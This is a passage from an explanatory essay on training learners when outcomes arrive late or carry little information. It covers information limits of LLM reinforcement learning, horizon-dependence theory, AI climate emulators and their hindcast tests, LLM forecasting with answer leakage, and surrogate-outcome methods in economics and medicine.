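Ord gives several reasons to treat these numbers with caution. They are upper limits, and a model may learn less from either kind of training. Developers can also give partial credit. A test suite that reports how many of 31 tests a program passed can convey up to 5 bits instead of 1. A reward stored as a 32-bit number could in theory convey 32 bits, though Ord doubts that a model could extract more than a few useful bits. Intermediate checks raise the limit much further. A single grade for the six billion tokens of the Fermat proof would convey at most 1 bit, but the agents also got separate verdicts on more than 10,000 theorems as they worked.

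The last caveat is that some bits are more useful than others. It is nearly always useful to know whether a model solved its task, but the exact wording of a hasty forum comment has very little value. Ord concedes that his argument may be much weaker than it first seems.

He still had to explain why reinforcement learning had worked so well by 2025. He guessed that it teaches narrow skills very well but does little to broaden what a model can do. As evidence, he pointed to DeepMind's early game-playing agents, which became superhuman at one game but were usually hindered by training on a second. Those agents had no earlier training, however, so they are weak evidence about models already trained on much of the internet.

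### Pass rates and the worth of a bit

The podcaster Dwarkesh Patel extended the argument in *bits per sample* (2025) by splitting it into two factors:

$$\frac{\text{bits}}{\text{compute}} = \frac{\text{samples}}{\text{compute}} \times \frac{\text{bits}}{\text{sample}}$$

Ord's calculation is mainly about samples per unit of compute, which are few because each episode takes so many tokens. Patel argues that each sample also provides few bits for most of training. To isolate this, he imagines a question with a one-token answer. In supervised learning, the model sees the right answer and gains $-\log_2 p$ bits, where $p$ is the probability it had assigned to that answer. In reinforcement learning, it finds out only whether its guess was right.

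| Chance of the right answer | Bits from seeing the answer | Bits from pass/fail |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100,000 | 16.6 | 0.0002 |
| 1 in 1,000 | 10.0 | 0.011 |
| 1 in 10 | 3.3 | 0.47 |
| 1 in 2 | 1.0 | 1.0 |
| 9 in 10 | 0.15 | 0.47 |

At pass rates above 50%, the pass/fail signal carries more information. But Patel argues that each tenfold improvement in the pass rate takes about the same amount of compute, based on the power laws that relate a model's performance to its training compute. A learner that starts at 1 in 100,000 would then make four of its five tenfold improvements at pass rates below 10%, where each attempt yields less than half a bit.

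In practice, developers can avoid most of this stretch. Pre-training raises the pass rate before reinforcement learning begins, and a curriculum that moves from easy to hard tasks can keep it near 50%. Training a model against a copy of itself keeps the rate near 50% automatically, which helps explain the success of game-playing systems such as AlphaGo. Even with these methods, a pass/fail episode provides at most 1 bit of information, however long it is.

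*How Can LLM RL Work Despite Information Theoretic Inefficiency* (2026), a blog post that its author labels speculative, puts more weight on how useful the bits are than on how many there are. Reinforcement learning on language models often produces strong gains within ten updates, which would be very odd if only the number of bits mattered. The post attributes these gains to the reward measuring exactly what developers want, whereas most of the information in ordinary text is irrelevant to the task.

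The post's best evidence is a comparison with training a model to imitate its own successful attempts. Imitation provides a signal on every token, so by Ord's count it should work much better than reinforcement learning, yet it works less well. The post gives no figures for this, and the reason could also be that imitation discards the failed attempts, which reinforcement learning uses. The post also overstates its case by calling the reward bit all signal. The bit is accurate for the episode as a whole, but it is a very noisy estimate of any single action's worth.

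Still, the post and Ord's argument are compatible. A few well-targeted bits can be enough if the model is already close to the behaviour it needs. They can't teach a model a language from scratch, and the post also says that a model needs a reasonable pass rate before reinforcement learning can do much.

Patel points out that an entrepreneur who starts a second company has learned a great deal from the first, and very little of it comes from the single bit of whether that company succeeded. The entrepreneur also saw how customers, employees and investors reacted along the way. The basic policy gradient makes no direct use of such observations, but other learning algorithms can.

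### Whether information explains scaling

In a second 2025 essay, *How Well Does Reinforcement Learning Scale?*, Ord used charts of OpenAI's o1 and o3 reasoning models to estimate how much extra compute improves performance. Letting a model think 100 times longer typically raised its score on a benchmark from 20% to 80%. Getting the same gain from more reinforcement learning took about 10,000 times as much training compute. Using other researchers' estimates of how thinking time trades off against pre-training, Ord concluded that reinforcement learning compute would have to increase a millionfold to match a hundredfold increase in pre-training compute. He wrote that this was consistent with reinforcement learning's low information efficiency.

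A commenter pointed out that the argument has the wrong shape. If performance grows with the logarithm of compute $C$, a method that gets 10,000 times less information from each unit of compute follows the curve

$$a + b\log_{10}\frac{C}{10{,}000} = (a - 4b) + b\log_{10} C$$

The curve starts lower, but its slope $b$ is the same. A flatter slope requires information efficiency to fall as training goes on. The commenter suggested this could happen if the model gets too good at its tasks, its episodes get longer, or it overfits to the training problems.

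Ord agreed that the explanation didn't have quite the right shape and thought that longer episodes were part of the answer. R1's answers grew roughly linearly during training, from about 500 tokens to 9,000. If length grows in proportion to the number of episodes so far, total compute grows with the square of that number, so 100 times the compute allows only 10 times as many episodes, which halves the slope. Ord's estimate implies a slope one third of that for pre-training, so longer answers explain much of the gap but not all of it. The estimate is based on a few charts, mostly from one company, and the commenter guessed that the true slope was between a half and two thirds. Counting bits therefore helps explain why learning from scratch is so hard, but it is a poor guide to how fast a pre-trained model will improve.

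### When longer episodes need hardly any more attempts

Theorists studying a simpler version of the problem ask how many episodes a learner needs to find, with high probability, a policy whose average return is within $\varepsilon$ of the best possible, and how this number grows with the episode length $H$. In *Open Problem* (2018), Nan Jiang and Alekh Agarwal noted that the best results at the time showed almost no real dependence on $H$, even though most people find long tasks very hard. They suspected that technical assumptions had hidden the difficulty.

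*Settling the Horizon-Dependence of Sample Complexity in Reinforcement Learning* (Li, Wang and Yang, 2021) explains why the number of steps in an episode, $H$, was suspected of being the main obstacle to learning from a late reward. Earlier work usually capped the reward at each step at $1/H$, which rules out one big reward at the end. Jiang and Agarwal proposed capping only the total reward of an episode, at 1. They conjectured that the number of episodes needed for learning would then grow as a power of $H$, even in problems with very few situations and actions.

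Wang, Du, Yang and Kakade refuted the conjecture in 2020. According to Li and colleagues, their algorithm needs at most

$$\text{poly}\!\left(\frac{SA}{\varepsilon}\right)\log^3 H$$

episodes, where $S$ is the number of possible situations, $A$ is the number of actions, and "poly" stands for some fixed power. Going from a thousand steps to a million multiplies $\log^3 H$ by 8, whereas a bound proportional to $H$ would grow a thousandfold.

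The proof relies on reusing data. An episode collected with one policy also helps evaluate others, so the number of episodes needed grows only with the logarithm of the number of candidate policies. The number of candidate policies is a power of $H$, so its logarithm is proportional to $\log H$.

Suppose a machine has ten levels of wear. Each morning, an operator decides whether to run it or repair it, and an episode lasts a thousand days. Each day, the operator sees what running or repairing does at one level of wear. Longer episodes revisit the same ten levels more often, so they provide more data about the same few unknowns. Once the operator knows how the machine behaves, they can calculate the best policy, even if the only reward comes on the last day. This learner gets most of its information from watching what happens and only a little from the final reward, so the theorem is consistent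 with Ord's bit counts.

Later work removed the remaining dependence on length, at a price. Li and colleagues needed a number of episodes that is exponential in the number of situations. Zhou, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Asymptotically Optimal Regret for Reinforcement Learning without Horizon Dependence*, brought this down to roughly

$$\frac{SA}{\varepsilon^2} + \frac{S^8A^3}{\varepsilon}$$

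leaving out constants and logarithms of quantities other than $H$. When $\varepsilon$ is small enough, the first term dominates, and it matches the minimum for problems that last a single step. For the machine, with two actions and $\varepsilon = 0.1$, the first term is 2,000 but the second is 8 billion. An older bound that still contains $\log H$ comes to about 55,000 for a million-step episode, so for practical purposes it is far better. The newer result matters mainly as a matter of principle.

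These theorems apply to tasks where a learner can list all the situations, observe which one it is in, encounter the same ones repeatedly and start over many times. Maintaining a simple machine or managing a small warehouse can come close to meeting these conditions. The effects of an action must also stay the same throughout the episode. If they can change at every step, the number of unknowns grows with $H$, and Zhou and colleagues note that a dependence on episode length is then unavoidable in general.

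Most tasks that people care about have far too many situations to list. With 100,000 possible tokens, there are $10^{50}$ texts of ten tokens, and a language model will almost never process the same long text twice. Zhang, Lee and colleagues (2024), in *Horizon-Free Regret for Linear Markov Decision Processes*, extended the theory to problems with any number of situations, even infinitely many, provided that rewards and transitions follow linear formulas in a limited number of known features. But according to *Efficient Variance-Aware Reinforcement Learning in Time-Inhomogeneous Linear MDPs* (2026), whether an algorithm can achieve this in a practical running time is an open problem. Nobody has such features for an economy, and a government can't restart its economy. The theorems are also stated in terms of episodes, so they don't help with the calendar time each one takes.

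### One grade for the whole episode

The machine operator can watch the wear level, and the theory assumes that rewards depend on the current situation and action. Learning is harder when the learner gets only a total for the episode and has to infer what each step contributed. In *Do We Need to Verify Step by Step?*, Jia, Rakhlin and Xie (2025) compared this outcome supervision with process supervision, which reveals the reward of every step. They proved that, when learning from a fixed collection of past episodes, outcome supervision needs more data only by a factor polynomial in $H$.

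Their method first fits a reward for each step so that the rewards add up to the recorded totals. It then uses these estimates to label other episodes, which can train any algorithm that works with step rewards. The danger is that errors can cancel. If the fitted rewards are 5 too high in the first half of an episode and 5 too low in the second, the total is still right. But if many routes lead to the same situation in the middle and many lead on from it, the data combine each first half with many different second halves. The errors can then cancel in every combination only if all the first halves are off by the same amount and all the second halves by the opposite amount. Such errors don't affect which route looks best.

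The result depends on how well the data cover the situations and actions that a good policy would reach. Suppose that in past episodes the AI chose at random between two actions at each of 100 steps, and that its choices didn't affect which situation came next. The right action at any given step is then only 2 times rarer in the data than under the best policy, but the complete sequence of 100 right actions is about $10^{30}$ times rarer. Jia and colleagues proved that the result depends on the factor of 2 rather than the factor of $10^{30}$.

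This advantage disappears for a language model that treats each token as an action. The situation is the whole text so far, so different routes never lead to the same situation. Covering the situations therefore means covering complete texts. Jia and colleagues acknowledge this in their discussion of training on preferences. Their theorem is much better suited to tasks like delivery driving, where costs add up and the same junctions recur. It doesn't settle whether long reasoning needs step-by-step grades.

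*When Does Trajectory-Level Supervision Permit Efficient Offline Reinforcement Learning?* (Ren and Xie, 2026) works out how many more episodes training needs when only each episode's total reward is known. With step rewards between 0 and 1, the number of episodes grows as $H^4/\varepsilon^2$ instead of $H^3/\varepsilon^2$, where $H$ is the number of steps per episode and $\varepsilon$ is the allowed error. A 100-step task can therefore take about 100 times as many episodes, and no algorithm can avoid this in the worst case.

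A learner can need far more episodes when the outcome is all-or-nothing. One example is a lock with $H$ switches that opens only if every switch is in the right position. Ren and Xie proved that in tasks of this kind, a learner with only pass/fail records may need at least $2^{H-2}$ episodes to get close to the best policy. That is 256 episodes for 10 switches, about 260,000 for 20 and $3 \times 10^{29}$ for 100. The data cover every switch position well, but a failed attempt gives almost no information about which switches were wrong. If the lock clicked for each correct switch, a single attempt would reveal the whole combination.

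Such a gap can arise even in short tasks. Chen, Jia and colleagues (2025), in *Outcome-Based Online Reinforcement Learning*, let the learner choose its own episodes and found that outcome rewards suffice if a modest amount of data can cover everything that any policy might do. They also constructed two-step tasks that lack good coverage, in which the reward depends on $d$ unknown numbers. About $d^2/\varepsilon^2$ episodes are enough if the learner sees the reward for each step, but the number is exponential in $d$ if it sees only the sum, because the sum can hide the pattern that each reward would reveal on its own. So a developer can't tell from the number of steps alone whether a final grade will be enough.

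### When the effect of an early step fades

In many processes, later steps also blur the effect of earlier ones. Emadi (2026), in *The Critical Horizon*, models this with a factor $\eta$ below 1, the largest share of the signal about an early step that survives each later stage. With $n$ observed outcomes and an initial signal strength of $\Delta^2$, a learner can judge steps from the final result only up to a distance of about

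$$H_{\text{crit}} \approx \frac{\ln(n\Delta^2)}{\ln(1/\eta)}$$

Emadi's example is a semiconductor line with 50 stages, 10,000 tested wafers and $\Delta^2 = 0.2$. If $\eta = 0.85$, the limit is about 47 stages, so the factory needs at least one inspection along the way. If $\eta = 0.90$, the limit is 72 and a final test is enough. At $\eta = 0.85$, testing ten times as many wafers extends the limit by only 14 stages. Repeated attempts from the same starting point help even less when their results are correlated. With a correlation of 0.1, any number of attempts provides at most as much information as ten independent ones.

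The limit matters less when later steps actually wash out the effect of earlier ones. At a distance of 100 stages and $\eta = 0.85$, the learner would need about 57 million outcomes to judge the early step. But at a success rate of around 50%, that step would change the chance of success by less than 0.01 percentage points, so failing to learn about it would do little harm.

The problem is much worse when an early step is decisive and success is rare for other reasons. In the 100-step task where each step goes right 90% of the time, a mistake at the first step guarantees failure. But the learner fails 37,999 times out of 38,000 anyway, so it has almost no chance of learning that this mistake matters.

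## Climate prediction: learning when the outcome is decades away

A commenter in the 2022 exchange gave climate prediction as an example of a task that is hard to train AI for. Several groups have since trained AI models for it without waiting decades to see whether the predictions were right.

Most of these groups use ERA5, a reconstruction of the world's weather since 1940 that combines observations with a physical model. By the start of 2025, it held about 124,000 six-hour steps. Researchers can train a model to predict each step from the one before, such as the atmosphere at 6 p.m. from the atmosphere at noon, and check the prediction against the record. But scientists usually define climate as average weather over 30 years, and those 85 years contain only two complete, separate 30-year periods. They contain 56 overlapping periods if a new one starts each year, but neighbouring periods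 share 29 of their 30 years, so each adds very little information. Collecting a hundred separate periods would take 3,000 years, regardless of computing power.

Even two periods may be an overcount. Beucler, Neelin and colleagues (2026) point out in *Artificial intelligence pathways from weather to climate* that the historical record contains only one slow response to outside influences. Greenhouse gases, air pollution and land use all changed over the same decades, so their effects are hard to separate.

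### Why weather training may leave out the climate

A weather forecast is an initial-value problem, calculated from the current state of the atmosphere. That starting state stops mattering after roughly fifteen days, according to Michalak and Platt (2026) in *The Algorithmic Planet*. A climate projection is mainly a boundary-value problem, which means estimating how the statistics of the weather change when outside conditions such as greenhouse gases or sunlight change. Scientists can estimate how much warmer Junes in Paris will be by 2060, just as anyone can predict in January that July will be warmer, but they can't say whether it will rain there on 1 June 2060.

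A climate model doesn't have to get any particular day in 2060 right, which makes the task easier in one way. But a model can forecast weather very well and still be unable to predict climate change. In *¡AI Caramba!*, the climate scientist Gavin Schmidt (2024) noted that the leading AI weather models of the time didn't track greenhouse gases. They therefore had no climate sensitivity, the warming caused by a doubling of carbon dioxide. Schmidt added that supplying the missing inputs wouldn't be enough, because the record contains too little data to determine their effects.

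The warming trend is tiny over a single six-hour model step. *Benchmarking AIMIP models over the satellite era* (Baxter, Rucker and colleagues, 2026) reports that average land temperature in ERA5 rose by 0.96 °C between 1981 and 2014. That is about 0.00002 °C per step, while the temperature in one place can easily change by 10 °C between dawn and mid-afternoon. A network that ignored the trend would score almost as well in training. A constant error of 0.001 °C per step would be too small to notice in a weather forecast, but it would add up to about 1.5 °C in a year if nothing counteracted it.

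### Twelve hours of training, 81 years of simulation

Despite this, training on short steps works surprisingly well. ACE2, from the Allen Institute for AI, is a neural network with 450 million parameters that takes in the state of the atmosphere and predicts the state six hours later. Watt-Meyer, Henn and colleagues (*ACE2*, 2024) trained it to predict only two steps ahead, then fed its output back in as input about 118,000 times to simulate the years from 1940 to 2020.

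The simulated global temperature followed ERA5 closely from year to year, with an $R^2$ of 0.93 (1 is a perfect match). For comparison, two runs of a conventional physical model matched each other with an $R^2$ of 0.97. ACE2's accuracy was about the same in 2001–2010, which Watt-Meyer and colleagues had withheld from training. Testing a model's predictions against past data that wasn't used to train it is called hindcasting.

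However, ACE2 received the observed sea surface temperature throughout the run, and Watt-Meyer and colleagues attribute the long-term trends largely to that input. The experiment shows that a model can learn from twelve-hour forecasts how the atmosphere behaves over decades when the sea temperatures are supplied, but a forecast of the climate in 2060 would have to predict those temperatures as well.

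The developers also made some use of long-run results. Beucler and colleagues report that the version of ACE2 with the lowest short-range error isn't necessarily the one with the most accurate climate. One remedy is to run several five-year simulations after each pass through the training data and keep the version with the best long-run averages. This choice acts as a late reward, but it provides very little information. Choosing the best of 30 versions, for instance, provides at most $\log_2 30$, or about 5 bits. The rest of the learning comes from the six-hour steps.

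### Learned parts inside physical equations

A conventional climate model solves equations for the movement of air and adds approximate formulas for processes too small for its grid, such as cloud formation. *Neural General Circulation Models for Weather and Climate* (Kochkov, Yuval and colleagues, 2023) describes NeuralGCM, a Google model that keeps the equations for large-scale movement and replaces the formulas with a neural network that handles one vertical column of air at a time. The whole program is differentiable, so the training algorithm can calculate how each parameter affected the error of a forecast several days long, even through hundreds of simulation steps. An agent acting in the real world has no differentiable formula for its surroundings, so it must estimate from samples how much each action contributed to the outcome.

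Kochkov and colleagues first trained their model on six-hour forecasts, then gradually lengthened these to between three and five days. They then started 37 simulations of 40 years each, using observed sea temperatures. Fifteen became numerically unstable and didn't finish, but the other 22 all reproduced the observed global warming trend. The model also gave sensible results with seas 1 or 2 °C warmer. At 4 °C its response went wrong, and the simulated climate drifted.

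The paper calls these results strong evidence that learning to predict weather is a good way to tune a model for climate. It also says that some processes, such as the way clouds respond to warming, will probably need a different kind of training because they matter greatly for the climate but barely affect the weather over a few days. More generally, short-term feedback seems able to teach long-run behaviour to the extent that this behaviour comes from processes that already show up in the short run.

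### Withheld years and warmer seas

The largest test so far is the AI Model Intercomparison Project (AIMIP). *AIMIP Phase 1* (Henn, Bretherton and colleagues, 2026) compared eight models from six groups. The rules allowed training only on ERA5 data from 1979 to 2014 and reserved 2015–2024 for testing. The rules also banned carbon dioxide as an input because its concentration rises steadily, so a model could infer the date from it and memorize when each major El Niño, the recurring warming of the tropical Pacific, occurred.

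On average conditions, most of the AI models came closer to ERA5 than a respected physical model did, although they had the advantage of training on ERA5. They were much less accurate on changes in climate. Five of the eight followed the extra warming of the test decade reasonably well, but Baxter and colleagues found that the other three, including a version of ACE2 without carbon dioxide, were between 0.85 and 1.1 °C too cold over land. DLESyM, one of the better models, had trained on data up to mid-2016, which included part of the test decade.

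Ten years is also a short period for testing climate predictions. Henn and colleagues found that trends over the test decade were noisy. There is little to compare those trends with, because *AIMIP*'s physical counterparts consistently run only to 2014, as *A Comparison of Uncertainty in AI and Dynamical Climate Ensembles* (2026) notes.

The organizers therefore added a test outside the historical range, raising all sea temperatures by 2 or 4 °C. There are no observations of such a world, but physical models agree that the land should warm more than the sea. NeuralGCM and DLESyM came fairly close to this pattern. The three models that had missed the recent warming made the land colder, which is physically implausible. DLESyM again had some advantage, because it fills in the land areas of its input from nearby sea temperatures, so its land input was warmed as well.

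Baxter and colleagues checked whether the same models got right answers for the wrong reasons. Their clearest example is a wind pattern high above the equator that reverses direction roughly every 14 months. One model, cBottle, had a correlation of 0.98 with the observed cycle during its training years, and a test on those years alone would have ranked it first. From 2015 the correlation was −0.1. The model generates each snapshot separately from the date and the sea temperatures, so it cannot carry a cycle forward. It had apparently learned which winds went with which sea temperature patterns in the training record, and had no such pairings to draw on for later years.

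The AI models' results also differed widely from each other. For land warming between 1981 and 2014, 90% of the AI simulations fell between −0.28 and 1.18 °C, compared with 0.63 to 1.06 °C for physical models. Across the measures of temperature and humidity, the AI models' spread was two to six times as wide as the physical models'. The AI models were all trained on essentially the same data, so the data evidently left much of their behavior on these measures undetermined.

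### Making the missing cases in a simulator

One thing that the record leaves undetermined is how to divide the warming between its causes. Suppose that land temperature depends on sea temperature $S$ and carbon dioxide $C$ according to

$$T = aS + bC$$

If $C$ always rose in step with $S$, so that $C = kS$, then $T = (a + bk)S$. The data determine the sum $a + bk$ but not $a$ and $b$ separately, so a model can attribute everything to the sea or everything to carbon dioxide and fit the past equally well.

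ACE2 seems to have gone wrong in this way. Baxter and colleagues ran the original version, which takes carbon dioxide as an input, with observed sea temperatures but constant carbon dioxide, and the warming over land disappeared. In physical models, about two thirds of that warming remains when greenhouse gases and other outside influences stay at preindustrial levels, because warmer seas heat the land.

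Clark, Arcomano and colleagues (2026), in *Disentangling the effects of sea surface temperature and CO2*, fixed the problem by producing cases missing from the historical record. They trained a new ACE model on the output of a physical model, which can simulate any combination of conditions. The key addition was nine five-year simulations in which the sea warmed by 1 °C a year while carbon dioxide jumped every 30 days to a random level between a quarter and four times a central value. In these runs $C$ no longer follows $S$, so a learner can estimate $a$ and $b$ separately.

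The new model's temperature map differed from the physical model's by only 0.22 °C when the seas were 4 °C warmer. The new model also handled a sudden quadrupling of carbon dioxide. An earlier ACE model had warmed almost immediately, when the warming should have taken much longer, violating conservation of energy. The new model was trained on 90 years of data, compared with 120 and about 132 for its two predecessors, so the variety of the cases mattered more than their number.

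In one of four 1,000-year runs, the new model's simulated world suddenly warmed by 1.6 °C over about eight years, starting in year 506, for no known reason. A more fundamental problem is that the model learned to imitate a simulator. Like a chess program playing simulated games, it can get as many training cases as it needs without its developers having to wait for real outcomes. But a chess program practises under the real rules of chess, whereas a climate simulator only approximates the Earth, and Clark and colleagues acknowledge that their model inherits the simulator's errors.

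These errors could be large. Quanta Magazine's *Climate Physicists Face the Ghosts in Their Machines* (2026) reports that if emissions continue at the current rate, some simulations predict 2 °C of warming over the next 50 or so years and others predict 6 °C. More than half of the variation comes from how the simulations treat clouds. An emulator can reproduce one of these models very accurately and still be wrong about actual warming by several degrees.

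### How much physics is enough

Clouds are also central to a dispute over how to build the next generation of models. Tapio Schneider of Caltech leads the Climate Modeling Alliance, whose model keeps the physical equations and uses machine learning to set the terms that represent clouds. His team trained an algorithm on a library of more than 8,000 detailed cloud simulations. Chris Bretherton of the Allen Institute, who spent decades studying clouds, came to doubt that any such terms could represent clouds accurately. His group's ACE2 model learns from the observed atmosphere, which already includes the effects of real clouds.

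A test by the UK's national weather service gives some support to Bretherton's approach. According to Quanta Magazine, ACE2 predicted temperature and rainfall three months ahead nearly as well as the best physics-based system over a 23-year period that began in 1993, and each simulation took two minutes. But the standard version of ACE2 had trained on data up to 1995 and again from 2011, so its training data probably included some of the test years. Predicting a season ahead is also much closer to forecasting the weather than to predicting the climate of 2060.

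Schneider's approach uses slow outcomes differently. According to Beucler and colleagues, the Climate Modeling Alliance adjusts its model until long-run statistics such as average cloud cover match observations, instead of training it on successive weather states. This evaluates the model directly on climate, but only on the present climate. Schmidt expected in 2024 that models with learned components would disagree about climate sensitivity about as much as older models, because present-day observations can't determine how clouds and other feedbacks will respond.

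Snow is a more hopeful case because the snow of a warmer world probably resembles snow that already exists at a lower latitude or altitude. A learned component can therefore rely on today's observations, and the alliance uses one. Clouds are harder because they respond both to temperature and directly to carbon dioxide, and the two have risen together in the record, which makes their effects hard to separate. This suggests learning from data where present conditions already cover those of the future, and relying on physics elsewhere.

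The dispute is narrower than it sounds. Schneider and Bretherton both co-authored the review by Beucler and colleagues, which says that developers of AI climate models must, at a minimum, be able to vary each outside influence independently and must test the model under conditions unlike those in its training data. Clark and colleagues' results show that physics can enter through the training data as well as through the model's equations. A built-in rule that conserves energy helped only partly when they left out the random carbon dioxide runs, and it was no longer critical when they included them. But there is little evidence so far that a model can learn the climate's response to new conditions from the historical record alone.

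### Predicting and acting

All of these methods take advantage of the fact that a forecaster leaves the weather unchanged. One can train a model today on the weather of 1950 and grade every step, because the weather would have been the same whatever the model predicted. An adviser on climate policy is in a much worse position, since nobody can rerun the century. To grade advice given in 2030, one would need

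$$Y(\text{advice followed}) - Y(\text{advice ignored})$$

where $Y$ is the outcome in 2060. The world supplies only one of the two terms, however long one waits.

Michalak and Platt give the example of aircraft condensation trails, which can spread into thin clouds and warm the planet. Predicting where a trail will form suits AI well, because satellite images provide plenty of labelled cases. Estimating how much warming a trail causes is far harder, because nobody can observe the same sky without the plane.

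An airline could test contrail avoidance by diverting flights at random and comparing the average results for diverted and undiverted flights. This would reveal the typical effect of a diversion, though not the effect of each one. A company can test prices or advertisements the same way. Climate policy can't be tested like this, so the adviser has to rely on a model of what would have happened otherwise.

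A learned climate model can predict very well and still be wrong about what would happen under different conditions. ACE2 reproduced 81 years of global temperature, but it gave the wrong answer when researchers tested it with the same sea surface temperatures and less carbon dioxide. Accuracy on the historical record is therefore weak evidence that a model can compare policies. The intermediate feedback that makes forecasting learnable covers only what happened, and comparing policies requires predicting outcomes under conditions that never occurred.

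### Forecasting world events

Physical models can fill some of the gaps in the climate record. No comparable models exist for wars, elections or technological change, so developers train language models on questions that have already resolved, such as whether a bill passed by a certain date. They usually grade the forecasts with the Brier score, the average squared difference between the stated probability and the outcome, which counts as 1 if the event happened and 0 if it didn't. A perfect forecaster scores 0, and always answering 50% scores 0.25.

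*Approaching Human-Level Forecasting with Language Models* (2024), by Danny Halawi and colleagues, describes an early system of this kind. It searched for news articles and used a version of GPT-4 further trained on its own reasoning from cases where its forecast had beaten the human crowd. On questions from after the models' training data ended, its Brier score was 0.179, worse than the crowd's 0.149. In *Outcome-based Reinforcement Learning to Predict the Future* (2025), Benjamin Turtel and colleagues used the outcomes themselves as rewards. Their 14-billion-parameter model, trained on questions from the prediction market Polymarket, matched the accuracy of OpenAI's much larger o1.

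The main danger is that the answer leaks into the training data. A model trained on news from 2024 can recall the result of the 2024 election instead of forecasting it. *Pitfalls in Evaluating Language Model Forecasters* (Daniel Paleka and colleagues, 2025) describes less obvious leaks. A search engine restricted to old articles may still return pages updated later. The choice of questions can also reveal the answer. If a question about whether something will happen before 2040 has already resolved in 2026, the answer must be yes.

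Leakage also limits the length of the forecasts a model can be trained on. If its training text ends in January 2026, the only safe questions in December 2026 are those that opened and resolved within the past eleven months. To train on 20-year forecasts, developers would need a model trained on nothing written in the past 20 years. They could build one, but it would have much less text to learn from, and its forecasts could still be graded against only one history.

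The best AI models have been catching up with the best human forecasters on short-term questions. In October 2025, the Forecasting Research Institute reported results from ForecastBench, its continuing comparison of the two. Superforecasters, people with an outstanding record of accurate forecasts, had a Brier score of 0.081, and the best language model had 0.101. Based on the rate of improvement up to then, the institute expected models to match superforecasters around November 2026. Outperforming people on short-term questions would not show much about the accuracy of models' forecasts for 2050, because nobody can score those forecasts yet.

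Evidence about people's long-range forecasts is scarce for the same reason. Philip Tetlock and colleagues (2023) checked forecasts that experts had made in 1988 and 1997 about events over the following 5, 10 and 25 years. They chose subjects that change slowly, which gave the experts a fair chance. Specialists beat generalists at predicting which countries would acquire nuclear weapons, but not at predicting changes to national borders. Accuracy also fell faster as forecasts reached further ahead on subjects where expertise hadn't improved shorter-range forecasts.

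The study took 25 years and covers two rounds of forecasts, so it is limited evidence about long-range judgement in general. Still, the specialists can hardly have practised on many graded 25-year forecasts. Whatever advantage they had on nuclear weapons must have come mostly from other sources, such as history, shorter-term experience and an understanding of how states behave.

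## Rewarding an early sign of the outcome

Medical researchers faced late outcomes long before AI developers did. A trial of a cancer drug may need many years to show whether patients live longer, so researchers often measure whether tumours shrink instead. Tumour shrinkage is then a surrogate, an early measurement that stands in for a late outcome. A training algorithm can also use a surrogate, by rewarding an action as soon as the early sign appears. It is hard to find a sign that still predicts the outcome once somebody is trying to change the sign.

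### The surrogate index

Athey, Chetty and colleagues (2025), in *The Surrogate Index*, give a general recipe that needs two sets of data. One comes from past cases and contains both the early signs and the late outcome. The other comes from an experiment with a new action and contains only the early signs. From the past cases, one learns the average outcome for each combination of signs:

$$\mu(s,x) = \mathbb{E}[\,Y \mid S = s,\; X = x\,]$$

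Here $S$ stands for the early signs, $X$ for background facts such as a person's age, and $Y$ for the late outcome. The function $\mu$ is the surrogate index. The estimated long-run effect is the average index for people in the experiment who got the treatment, minus the average for those who didn't.

Suppose a school system tries smaller classes and wants to know how they will affect graduation years later. In past records, each extra point in mathematics is associated with a 0.5 percentage point higher chance of graduating, and each extra point in reading with a 0.3 percentage point higher chance. If smaller classes raise scores by 4 points in mathematics and 2 in reading, the estimated effect on graduation is $4 \times 0.5 + 2 \times 0.3 = 2.6$ percentage points. The index is similar to a value function, since both use current observations to estimate later outcomes.

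The method depends on three assumptions. The first is that the experiment assigns the treatment at random, or as good as at random after accounting for $X$.

The second assumption, surrogacy, goes back to the statistician Ross Prentice in 1989. It requires that, among people with the same early signs and background, the outcome doesn't depend on who got the treatment. The treatment must therefore affect the outcome only through the measured signs. If smaller classes also make pupils more confident, and confidence helps them graduate without raising their test scores, the index misses that benefit. Surrogacy also requires that no hidden factor influences both the signs and the outcome.

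The third condition is comparability, which means the signs must predict the outcome in the experiment the same way they did in the past cases. For example, a test score that predicted graduation in 1990 may not predict it in 2026.

Athey and colleagues prove that the two data sets can't test these assumptions, because nobody in them has both a known treatment and a known outcome. But small violations of surrogacy cause only small errors. If the treatment shifts the outcome by at most 2 points among people with identical signs, and the other assumptions hold, the estimate is off by at most 2 points.

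### Predicting nine years from six quarters

In the late 1980s, California ran a randomized trial of GAIN, a programme that helped welfare recipients find work. In Riverside, 4,405 people entered the programme and 1,040 were in the control group. Over the next nine years, the programme raised employment by an average of 6.4 percentage points.

Athey and colleagues asked how early one could have known this. They set aside Riverside's late outcomes and learned the index from 13,725 people at three other Californian sites. The early signs were employment, earnings and welfare payments in the first few quarters. For comparison, they calculated a naive estimate, which assumes that the average effect so far will last.

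| Quarters of early data | Naive estimate | Surrogate index |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4.9 | 1.1 |
| 3 | 10.4 | 4.2 |
| 6 | 11.7 | 6.1 |
| 12 | 10.8 | 6.5 |

After six quarters, the index was within 0.3 points of the true effect, while the naive estimate was nearly double it. The naive estimate was too high because the programme's effect faded over time, which the index accounted for by using data from the other sites to estimate how well an early job predicts employment years later.

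The test was somewhat easier than it looks, because the nine-year average includes the first six quarters. Those quarters account for about 2 of the 6.4 points, so the index had to predict only the remaining 4.4, and it predicted about 4.1. A bigger problem is that nobody in 1990 could have known that six quarters were enough. After three quarters, the index gave 4.2 points with a small standard error, and nobody could have told from the early data that this was too low. Athey and colleagues therefore suggest building a library of indices that have already matched long-run results in several programmes.

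They could also check the assumptions, since they had the late outcomes. With six quarters of signs, surrogacy held up well, but comparability failed. People in Riverside ended up working about 1 percentage point less than people elsewhere with the same early record. The estimate may still have been accurate because a gap that is the same for everyone cancels out when one subtracts the control group from the treatment group. The estimate depended mostly on the surrogacy assumption, because without it the six-quarter data would have been compatible with any effect between −18.6 and +12.4 points.

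Building the index also required data on people whose nine-year outcomes were already known. The index shortens the wait to evaluate a new action only if someone has already observed the long-term outcomes of comparable actions.

### When the sign improves and the outcome gets worse

Patients who have many extra heartbeats after a heart attack are more likely to die suddenly, and in the 1980s doctors prescribed drugs to suppress these beats. The Cardiac Arrhythmia Suppression Trial (CAST) tested whether two of the drugs, encainide and flecainide, saved lives. It admitted only patients whose extra beats the drugs could suppress, so treatment was sure to improve this early sign. According to the medical digest Journal Watch (1991), after an average of ten months 63 of 755 patients on the drugs (8.3%) had died, compared with 26 of 743 (3.5%) on placebo. Doctors prescribed the drugs to prevent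 deaths from irregular heartbeats, but the review *Flecainide in Structural Heart Disease* reports that they multiplied the risk of such deaths by 3.6.

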